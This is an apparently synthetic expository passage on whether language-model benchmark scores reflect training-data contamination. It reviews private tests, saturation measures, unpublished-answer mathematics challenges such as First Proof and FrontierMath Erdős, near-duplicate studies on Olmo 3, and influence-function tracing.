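But as with GSM8K, a small gap doesn't prove that OpenAI kept the accessible problems out of its training data. The gap would have been more informative in 2025, when models failed most of the problems.

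Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also scored highly on FrontierMath, although Anthropic did not have the access that OpenAI had. TNW, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's launch post gave the model a score of 87.8%, then 78%, and finally 83%. These revisions are a reason to distrust small differences, but even the lowest figure is far above anything a model achieved in 2025. Special access may have helped OpenAI's models, but it can't be the main reason for the rise across the industry.

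The faulty problems could provide another test of memorization. If the original answer to a problem was 12 and the corrected answer is 18, a model that had learned the old solution would tend to answer 12. Astra's near-perfect score on the revised set suggests that it wasn't reproducing old mistakes. This is good evidence only for problems where the answer changed, and only if OpenAI didn't have the corrected solutions.

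Keeping a test set private does less to rule out the looser versions of the objection. Mathematicians write research-level problems using theorems and techniques from published papers, and a model has probably been trained on many of the same papers. For some problems, the decisive step may be in a single paper, which would be contamination through the source. For others, a solver may have to combine results that nobody had combined before. We can't tell from the total score how many problems belong in each group.

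### Do private tests last longer?

If models do well on public tests mainly because the items have leaked, private tests should remain useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, using 60 text-based benchmarks. They call a benchmark *saturated* when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the best models. By their measure, 29 of the 60 were highly saturated, and they found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks.

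They measure saturation from the score of the best model, s₁, the score of the fifth-best, s₅, and the number of test items, n. First they estimate the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

The saturation index is then

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

It is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with the uncertainty and close to 0 when the difference is large. Dividing by √n instead of the usual n makes the uncertainty larger, which keeps very large benchmarks from dominating the results.

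A benchmark can have a high index even if every model fails it. In May 2025, the top five systems on ARC-AGI-2's 120 semi-private tasks scored between 1.6% and 3.0%. The formula gives an uncertainty of about 6.4 points and an index of about 0.95. Akhtar and colleagues recognize this problem and call a test "stagnated" when models are stuck well below the ceiling, but the index doesn't distinguish such tests from those on which models score near the ceiling. So a similar index for public and private tests doesn't mean that models score equally well on them.

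The comparison also includes only four private benchmarks. If two were saturated, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. A study this small could easily miss a large benefit from keeping tests private, so Akhtar and colleagues go too far when they say their result rejects the hypothesis that public tests saturate faster.

If the result holds up in a larger sample, it would be evidence against leaked items being the main reason public tests stop distinguishing between models. The simplest alternative is that models have become better at the tasks, which would bring their scores closer together on both public and private tests. Akhtar and colleagues put more weight on repeated exposure. They argue that "secrecy alone does not prevent compression" of the scores once developers know what a test is like, because developers can train for its kind of question.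 That would fit what Chollet and colleagues suspect about ARC-AGI-2.

The study can't distinguish these explanations. Among benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old. But this difference was not statistically significant in a simple comparison by age, and models have had more time both to improve and to adapt to the older tests. Private tests might also saturate because their questions leak through developers' servers.

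Examiners could make a better comparison by starting with one pool of questions and publishing a random half, so that both halves would have the same age, subject and difficulty. If questions leak from the public half, scores should rise faster on that half. If models improve in general or developers train for the style of the test, scores should rise equally on both halves. To tell general improvement from training for the style, the examiners would also need to test the same skill in a format that developers haven't seen.

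## What do successes on questions with no published answer show?

Some questions have no published answer. If nobody has written down a solution, the training data can't contain it, either word for word or in paraphrase. A correct answer therefore rules out both the exact-item and the paraphrase version of the objection more completely than success on any other test, even a private one, whose answer key could leak.

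The argument only works if no written answer exists, which is harder to establish than it sounds. Testers have tried three kinds of question: those that mathematicians have solved without publishing the answer, those that nobody has solved, and those about events that haven't happened yet.

### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten research questions in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Each question had come up in the work of one of them, who had proved the answer in about five pages or less but had not made it public. One question is whether every network contains a large group of points with few links among them, where "few" has a precise algebraic meaning.

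The mathematicians first tried about 20 candidate questions on commercial models and dropped any for which the models found an earlier answer that they had missed themselves. They then put encrypted copies of their proofs on a website and released the readable versions on 13 February. The trials sent the questions to Google and OpenAI, which keep such conversations for at least a few days, but the mathematicians tried to keep the proofs private.

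Anyone could attempt the questions, and there was no formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, language models collectively solved at least six of the ten. But the organizers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check, and they often couldn't tell how much a mathematician had helped. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts. Because the questions had no published answers, the six solutions can't have been copies, but some of the ideas in them may have come from people.

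For the next round, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every test themselves and gave the models no human help. They asked the mathematicians who supplied the problems not to discuss them with any AI system whose provider kept a record. They dropped two candidate problems because, in preliminary tests, a model found published results that nearly settled them. Thirty experts then graded 39 proofs from four systems without knowing which system had written each proof. On seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that passed.

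The referees' reports also give some idea of how much the systems took from the literature. Problem 2 was about Möbius bands, the loops you get by giving a strip a half twist and joining its ends. Richard Schwartz, who wrote the problem, had already published a solution to a similar one. Three systems solved the new problem, all by adapting his earlier proof. One of them followed parts of his paper line by line, down to the labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. The training data probably contained something close to a template for the answer, though not the answer itself.

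One system solved Problem 5, about equations with random noise, by a new approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. On Problem 3, a system found some apparently new results but didn't recognize that its main tool was a known conjecture in another form, so it missed a published theorem that would have settled many more cases. A model can therefore fail to connect a problem to a useful text in the literature.

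In October 2026, the organizers tested five systems on ten new problems, with proofs of up to 12 pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the scores, and First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the models. A *harness* is a program that calls a model many times and checks its work.

| System | Main model | Problems solved |
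|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, an academic harness | GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean, an academic harness | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize, an open-weight system | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege submitted answers to only five problems, since this round penalized wrong answers. Together, the systems solved all ten problems. The top three could search the web, so they could have found relevant papers that weren't in their training data, but not the solutions, because the organizers ran the tests from 2 to 5 October and published the solutions on 14 October.

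First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous round, though the problems were different. The referees judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Missing citations make it harder to tell which steps a model took from published work and which it worked out itself.

### Forgotten solutions to Erdős problems

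If nobody knows the answer to a problem, no mathematician can have accidentally revealed it. But a problem can seem unsolved simply because everybody has forgotten the solution.

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of mathematical problems. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom started a website to catalogue them. By September 2026 it contained 1,217 problems, 652 of them listed as unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). In practice, "open" on the site means that Bloom and his contributors don't know of a solution.

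In October 2025, people credited GPT-5 with solving ten problems that the site listed as open, but the solutions were already in published papers. Scientific American traces the episode to the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney, who was using ChatGPT to search the literature and got a reference for one of the problems. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently gone to work for OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine others and partial solutions to 11 more. This was useful work, but GPT-5 hadn't solved the problems. The sceptics were right that the answers already existed in writing, whether the model remembered the papers or looked them up.

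The mathematician Terence Tao started a public record of what AI tools have contributed to the Erdős problems. According to the record, these tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved in the following months, mostly through literature searches.

A few months after the GPT-5 episode, an AI system solved problem 728 more or less on its own. Tao wrote that the result was new as far as anyone knew, although people had found similar results with similar proofs. He added that in most previous cases of this kind, somebody later found an earlier solution. In those cases, guessing that an earlier solution existed would have been right more often than not.

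An example with invented numbers shows why this happened and why it needn't continue. Suppose a model tries 1,000 neglected problems. Forgotten papers contain solutions to 100 of them, and the model finds or remembers every one. It also solves 2% of the other 900 by itself, or 18. Then 100 of its 118 successes, or 85%, have an earlier source. Among 1,000 famous problems, perhaps only one has a forgotten solution. If the model finds that one and solves 0.5% of the rest by itself, or about five, only one in six of its successes has an earlier source.

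The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that the problems on Bloom's site vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier ones. But a problem comes off the open list when somebody finds a forgotten solution to it, so the literature searches of 2025 left problems that are less likely to have one and are therefore a better test.

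Models also began to solve more famous problems. Physics World describes one that Liam Price gave to a language model after mathematicians had worked on it for 60 years. They had all started from Erdős's framing in terms of probability, but the model took a different approach and solved it in less than a page. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had published several partial results on the conjecture, and they would probably have known if someone had already settled it.

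### FrontierMath Erdős

Announcements of solved problems, like the olympiad scores, leave out the failures. Tao raised this concern in his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). One remedy is to choose the problems at random, as *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) did with conjectures from recent papers. Another is to fix a list in advance and report every attempt.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used the second approach in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. He required that a solution to any of them, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received a great deal of attention for decades, so a forgotten solution is unlikely.

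The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A program then checks every step and confirms that the model has proved exactly the stated conjecture. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It can't use the internet, but it has an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying setups, and it solved five in all.

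| Conjecture | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score is two, because only conjectures 74 and 126 were solved within the budget. Five better reflects what Astra could do with more money, but reaching that number took over $220,000 of computation. A further 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures all failed.

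The low scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the disproof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized.

Conjecture 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of n numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets in which the largest number was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that this fraction can be as small as you like, so the conjecture is false.

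A model that only repeated what people had written would probably have tried to prove this conjecture. The same goes for conjecture 74, about colouring infinite networks, where Erdős and his co-authors had also suspected the opposite of what Astra proved. Astra's repeated solutions to the same problem are further evidence against recall, because a single memorized text wouldn't produce such varied arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought its four proofs of conjecture 126 contained three distinct arguments, and its six disproofs of conjecture 74 also contained three.

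The set is already losing some of its value for future models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, lists 17 of the conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them by OpenAI. All of these solutions came after June 2026, the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model Epoch had tested. For each later model, Epoch plans to leave out the conjectures solved before that model's cutoff.

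### How Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture

Conjecture 548 has a proof short enough to explain. It is about graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines called edges. A tree is a connected graph without closed loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, provided n is at least k.

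For trees with four points in a graph with nine points, the limit is (4 − 2) × 9/2 = 9 edges. Three separate triangles have nine points and nine edges, but they contain no tree with four points because each triangle has only three. If you add a tenth edge anywhere, the conjecture implies that the graph contains both trees with four points, which are a path and a star with three arms.

An easy proof shows that twice as many edges are enough, and mathematicians had proved the full conjecture for many special cases. In her collection of Erdős's graph problems, the mathematician Fan Chung called the conjecture "one of the most tantalizing problems in extremal graph theory".

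Astra's proof considers every possible order v₁, v₂, …, vₙ of the points. In each order, it counts the positions j at which vⱼ is a neighbour of v₁, meaning that an edge joins them. If the graph has m edges, the total over all orders is

2m(n − 1)!

This is because the numbers of neighbours of all the points add up to 2m, and each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders.

Now choose a tree with k points and pick one of them as its root. Go through an order from the start until the points so far contain a copy of the tree with its root at v₁. The main step of the proof is to show that, on average over all orders, at most k − 2 neighbours of v₁ come up before the copy is complete. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, this limit applies to all the neighbours, so

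2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain the tree.

The main step is easy to see for a star, which has a centre and k − 1 arms. With the centre as the root, the star is complete when the (k − 1)th neighbour of v₁ appears, so at most k − 2 neighbours appear before then. Astra's proof extends this to all trees by induction, working up from smaller cases to larger ones.

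Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Their summary of it doesn't use any earlier theorem or specialized lemma. The proof uses two standard techniques, induction and counting the same thing in two ways. The training data must contain thousands of examples of both, but the choice of what to count seems to be new.

They are more cautious about how original Astra's solutions are. Even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everybody had missed, and experts need time to recognize this. Lean's check makes an error in the proof very unlikely, but it doesn't show how new the ideas are.

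### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. It worked mostly from a single prompt and used an average of three hours' worth of computation per solution.

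Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, but somebody still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the manuscript. For those without Lean proofs, mathematicians have to check the reasoning, and OpenAI has warned that these could contain errors. Three have been withdrawn, all without Lean proofs, which leaves 719. We should treat the remaining manuscripts without Lean proofs as claims until experts have checked them.

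In September, OpenAI announced a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found it very hard to follow. James Maynard of Oxford said it had been difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

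Nobody has established that all the results are new, either. After the GPT-5 episode, novelty needs a separate check, because Lean accepts a correct proof whether or not it has been published before. If only 2% of the 372 families had a forgotten solution, that would be about seven families. Forgotten solutions are more likely for obscure problems than for the famous ones in the release.

The training data may also contain unpublished answers. In The Indian Express' *AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan refers to allegations of plagiarism involving chats that users considered private. If a mathematician worked out a solution with a chatbot and the company trained on that conversation, the answer would be in the data without having been published. The allegations don't establish that this happened, but outsiders can't rule it out,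 which is why First Proof insisted on providers that keep no record.

The experts' first reactions suggest that the release contains much more than old solutions. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments from mathematicians. Roman Sauer recognized a trick of his own, replacing a geometrical space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He and Sabine Braun had used it in a paper, which Hannah Alpert later extended in another. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". Sauer did not recognize the solutions themselves and called them "deeply creative", although their main ingredient was in the literature. Whether recombining known methods counts against the objection is a separate question.

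### Forecasting

The answer to a question about next month can't be in any training data. In a forecasting tournament, the organizers ask, for example, whether a parliament will pass a certain bill by the end of the month. Each entrant gives a probability, and the organizers score it once the outcome is known. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

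Memory of the outcome can't help here, but an entrant can do well without much insight. Suppose a tournament asks about 100 bills, and 10 of them pass. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Someone who knows only that about a tenth of such bills pass, and always answers 10%, scores

0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

A model can greatly improve its forecasting score by learning base rates, or how often events of a given kind happen, from its training data. It can also search the news and find, for example, that a vote is due on Tuesday and the government has a majority. In some tournaments, it can even see the average of the other entrants' forecasts and copy it. To show that a model adds something of its own, testers have to compare it with a simple base-rate forecast and with people who can read the same news.

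In the summer of 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of human entrants. But luck can strongly affect the result of a single tournament, and a ranking doesn't show how much of the success came from good judgement and how much from quick and thorough reading of the news.

Researchers who don't want to wait can ask about events that took place after a model's training cutoff. As with recent contests, a web search can then reveal the answer, even through an old page that its publisher has since updated. Testers have to limit the search to pages saved before the event or turn search off.

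## If the problem was new, was something like it already in the training data?

OpenAI's model produced two solutions that Roman Sauer had never seen, but their main ingredient was his own trick. New problems often resemble older ones, as the online matches for AIME 2025 also showed. So a sceptic who accepts that a problem was new can still say that its template, or at least its method, was in the training data. These are the weakest versions of the objection and also the hardest to test, because nearly every problem shares a method with some text.

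Some researchers search open training data for near-duplicates of a problem, then train models on them and measure the effect. Others start from a model's answer and estimate which training documents made it more probable.

### Near-duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text, including all the data from the later training stages and 1% of the pretraining data. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be similar for texts with similar content. For each test problem, they took the texts with the most similar embeddings and had a language model judge whether they were duplicates of the problem. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs that the first model had judged to be duplicates.

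They found near-duplicates this way for 76% of the CodeForces problems and 100% of the MBPP exercises. They also sorted the confirmed pairs by how the training text related to the test item. The table combines some of their categories.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| The same problem reworded, translated or in another programming language | 11.8% | 28.2% |
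| The complementary problem, or a more general one | 9.6% | 26.7% |
| A different problem solved by the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

In nearly two-thirds of the pairs, the training text posed a different problem and only the algorithm was the same, so the 76% does not prove that models have already seen the CodeForces problems.

Even when two problems share an algorithm, the solver may have to work out how to apply it. In one MBPP exercise, the task is to find the stretch of a binary string in which the zeros outnumber the ones by the most. In the matching training text, it is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. If you write 1 for every zero and −1 for every one, the string 1001000 becomes −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1. The largest sum is then 4, from everything after the first digit, and a well-known algorithm finds it. But the solver has to think of the substitution,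 because the training text doesn't mention it. Calling this pair a duplicate seems generous, even by the researchers' own definition.

They call their figures lower bounds, because the search covered so little of the pretraining data and the judge missed about 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. But the 76% could also be too high, because some of the confirmed duplicates may be false alarms. With 468 CodeForces problems and up to a hundred texts from each of five datasets, there were up to 234,000 pairs to judge, of which 1,150 were confirmed as duplicates. That is about one in 200, so a process that wrongly accepted one unrelated pair in 200 could have produced as many. The researchers checked the judge against hand-labelled pairs, but 23 CodeForces pairs of each kind were too few to rule out such a small error rate.

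The researchers then ran the confirmed pairs through the filters that developers have described in their publications. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The test is somewhat unfair to the filters, because the Olmo team had already filtered the data and what remained was partly what such filters miss. Developers also probably should not remove every text that teaches the same algorithm as a test problem, since that would mean deleting a good part of every programming textbook.

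### The ZebraLogic leak

Exact copies were a much clearer failure. ZebraLogic contains 1,000 logic puzzles in which clues determine, for example, who lives in which house. Spiesberger and colleagues found copies of at least 49.5% of them in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. For grids of 4 × 4 or larger, the share was about 70% or more.

The Olmo team had published the model's ZebraLogic score after each of the later training stages, so we can see roughly how much the leak helped. The score was 18.0% after the first stage, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no copies in the second stage's data, so the larger improvement of 10.4 points needs another explanation. They think the last 4.5 points probably came from training on the leaked puzzles.

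The model gained strikingly little from the leaked puzzles. Its training data contained copies of at least 495 puzzles, but it solved only about 329. Even if every puzzle it solved was a leaked one, it failed a third of the leaked puzzles. In reinforcement learning, a model earns a reward only when it finds a correct answer, so it may learn little from puzzles it never solves.

### Training on near-duplicates

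Spiesberger and colleagues used 250 murder mysteries from MuSR to measure the effect of near-duplicates. Each mystery comes from a plan that lists facts about two suspects, such as means, motive and opportunity. The solver has to name the murderer. The researchers generated new stories from half of the plans, sometimes changing the facts about the innocent suspect. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning for each story, and the researchers trained Olmo 3 on the results.

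Olmo 3's accuracy rose from 66% to about 87%, both on the half of the mysteries whose plans it had seen and on the other half. Training on exact copies had the same effect. Training on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates changed the score by less than three points, so a shared topic isn't enough to produce the gain. The score on TrueDetective, the control test, stayed flat.

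The model can't have remembered the murderers in the unseen half, so it must have learned something about how these stories work. Perhaps it learned to check means, motive and opportunity and to discount details that merely look suspicious. This is shallow generalization, and it supports the template version of the objection. But part of the gain came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning, accuracy reached about 82% instead of 87%.

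In real training data, near-duplicates would be mixed with millions of other texts. The researchers estimated from the MBPP results that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries, and trained three models on the mixture. The table shows accuracy on the unseen mysteries after ten passes through the data.

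| Model | Clean data | With near-duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Near-duplicates raised the scores by 10 to 11 points. The last row shows two effects of contamination. After training on exact copies, Qwen3.5 solved 100% of the mysteries it had seen and 75% of the others. Remembering particular mysteries explains most of that gap, but its score on the unseen mysteries also rose because it had practiced with this kind of story.

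This dose may be unrealistic for MuSR. The rate of 4 in 10,000 comes from MBPP, whose short exercises resemble many others online, whereas the search found no near-duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples, which affects how to interpret the results on the unseen half. For Olmo 3, some of the difference arose because the model trained on clean data got worse, falling from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. After five passes, the near-duplicates had given Olmo 3 no advantage.

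The models are small, and the control tests are weak. Olmo 3 scored close to guessing level on TrueDetective, and the control for the logic puzzles consisted of school science questions. With MBPP, where the control was more suitable, training on near-duplicates also improved results on another test, HumanEval. These near-duplicates were new Python solutions to the same exercises, with a comment above every line. Training on exact copies gave no such benefit, and the HumanEval score fell from 55% to 49%, though a drop of that size could be chance. The near-duplicates may have helped because several explained solutions to each exercise are good teaching material.

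Spiesberger and colleagues explicitly describe benchmark gains as confounded rather than illusory, meaning that a higher score mixes real improvement with the effect of near-duplicates.

### Reworded tests and practice for the task

In an earlier study, *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reworded items from three tests, MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. The models had at most 13 billion weights, yet they reached the level of GPT-4 on all three. This shows how badly a reworded copy can distort a score, but not how often that happens, since the researchers included the reworded items on purpose.

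They also found that string matching easily raises false alarms on multiple-choice tests, where different questions may have identical answer options.

A developer can also raise a score without using any version of the test items, just by having the model practise the kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this with 56 base models, which are models after pretraining and before the later stages. They fitted the equation

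accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computation spent on pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K, 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models caught up to within half a point of the newer ones on each test, which suggests that the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

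Memorized test items could also explain the original advantage, but another experiment makes this less likely. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no advantage in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, with lettered options, the newer models did better than the older ones. If they had memorized the answers, we would expect an advantage in both formats, so they seem instead to have been better at multiple-choice tests.

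For GSM8K, it is less clear that the models were only practising for a test. Working through 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model school mathematics, which is what the test is meant to measure. The results also concern differences between models trained with equal computation. After all the models had practised, scores still rose with computation, so practice for the test doesn't fully explain progress.

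### Tracing answers back to documents

The most direct way to find out whether a model relied on a document is to delete the document, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford this for millions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

influence of document x on an answer ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here d is the direction in which training on document x pushes the model's weights, and g is the direction that most increases the log-probability of the answer. If d and g point in similar directions, the document made the answer more probable. H describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and H⁻¹ corrects for this. In a toy model with two weights and no correction, let g be (2, 1). A document that pushes the weights by (1, 2) has an influence of 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and one that pushes them by (1, −2)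 has an influence of 0.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for the result of two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, or the solution of a linear equation. The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each answer.

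For factual questions, the researchers found the answer in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. They counted an answer as found even if its steps were spread across documents, with 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. The sample did contain documents with some of the steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but these weren't among the influential ones.

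The influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, code or a formula for computing a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that had different numbers. To check that this wasn't due to similar wording, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning, and mostly found no such correlation for them.

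So the models seem to have learned a procedure from many documents and applied it to new numbers. This supports the method version of the objection with evidence from inside the training process. With numbers from 1 to 9, there are only 729 problems of the form (a − b) × c, few enough to memorize, yet the models apparently didn't depend on documents that stated the answers.

However, the study used only a small sample of the training data, 2.5 billion tokens, because ranking the documents for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining the model. If the full data had 2.5 trillion tokens, a document that occurs only once would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, so the models could have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics, but acknowledge that their evidence isn't proof. They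 also left out the later training stages, where many near-duplicates turn up. They don't claim that contamination is harmless or that models never retrieve answers.

### Does the tracing work?

Influence scores are estimates, and until recently nobody had systematically checked them for pretraining by removing the relevant data and training again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small GPT-2-type models in *Under the Influence*. For example, they removed all sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself", trained a new model on the rest and confirmed that it had not learned the grammatical rule for these pronouns. Then they checked whether influence functions, applied to the model trained on all the data, would point to the removed sentences.

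On average they did, but unevenly. Among the ten sentences ranked most influential, up to 86% contained the right construction for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% did for reflexives, even though a plain keyword search found those perfectly. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both the city and the country. With the models trained on Wikipedia, most of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two.

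This weakens part of the comparison by Ruis and colleagues. If influence functions often miss the sentences that state a fact, they might also miss documents that contain the answer to an arithmetic problem. But this doesn't explain why the same documents with formulas and code kept coming up for different slope questions. Sindlinger and colleagues also didn't test reasoning, and their models were far smaller.

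*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without using influence functions. It compares a model's output probabilities with how often related phrases from the question and answer occur together in the pretraining data. The connection was strongest for factual questions, and it grew with model size only for those questions. In translation and reasoning, larger models produced more novel text.

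Researchers have studied the later training stages less. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to the worked solutions that models imitate after pretraining, and found that hard mathematics problems helped with programming. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that first trained on abstract data generated by simple algorithms then learned better from language, code and mathematics. If such data helps a model solve a word problem, the "something like it" in the training data may have no subject or words in common with the problem.

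### Too many combinations to have seen

Some arguments against the objection can be made without access to the training data, by comparing how many different problems a model can solve with how many texts it can have seen.

The philosopher Ned Block described the opposite extreme in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine whose programmers have stored every sensible conversation of up to an hour. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and replies with the next line. It would pass as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

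Block's machine only had to be conceivable to serve as a counterexample to the view that intelligent behaviour is all there is to intelligence. It fails as an account of real language models because there are too many possible conversations to store. If each word left ten sensible choices for the next, there would be 10⁵⁰ different exchanges of 50 words, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A model that copes with most of them can't be looking them up one by one.

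Skill-Mix, a test that Dingli Yu, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues published in 2023, addresses this question experimentally. It uses 101 skills, such as using a metaphor or committing a particular logical fallacy, and 100 topics. A program picks a topic and k skills at random, and the model has to write a few sentences on the topic that show all the skills. With k = 5, there are about 7.9 billion combinations.

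That sounds like more than anyone could have written about, but 10 trillion tokens of training text make 100 billion passages of 100 tokens each. So the number of combinations alone proves nothing. What matters is how often a given combination occurs. If a share t of passages is about the topic, each skill appears in a share s, and all of these are independent, then the expected number of passages with the whole combination is

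100 billion × t × sᵏ

The table gives this number for t = 1%.

| Skills to combine (k) | Each skill in 1% of passages | Each skill in 5% of passages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 125,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | about 310 |
| 6 | 0.001 | about 16 |

With rare skills and k = 5, roughly nine out of ten combinations would have no example in the data, while with more common skills, nearly all of them would have hundreds. The argument depends on choosing skills that are rare enough, or on increasing k. The formula also treats the skills as independent, which is doubtful. A writer who uses irony may well use metaphor too, and then there would be more examples than the formula gives.

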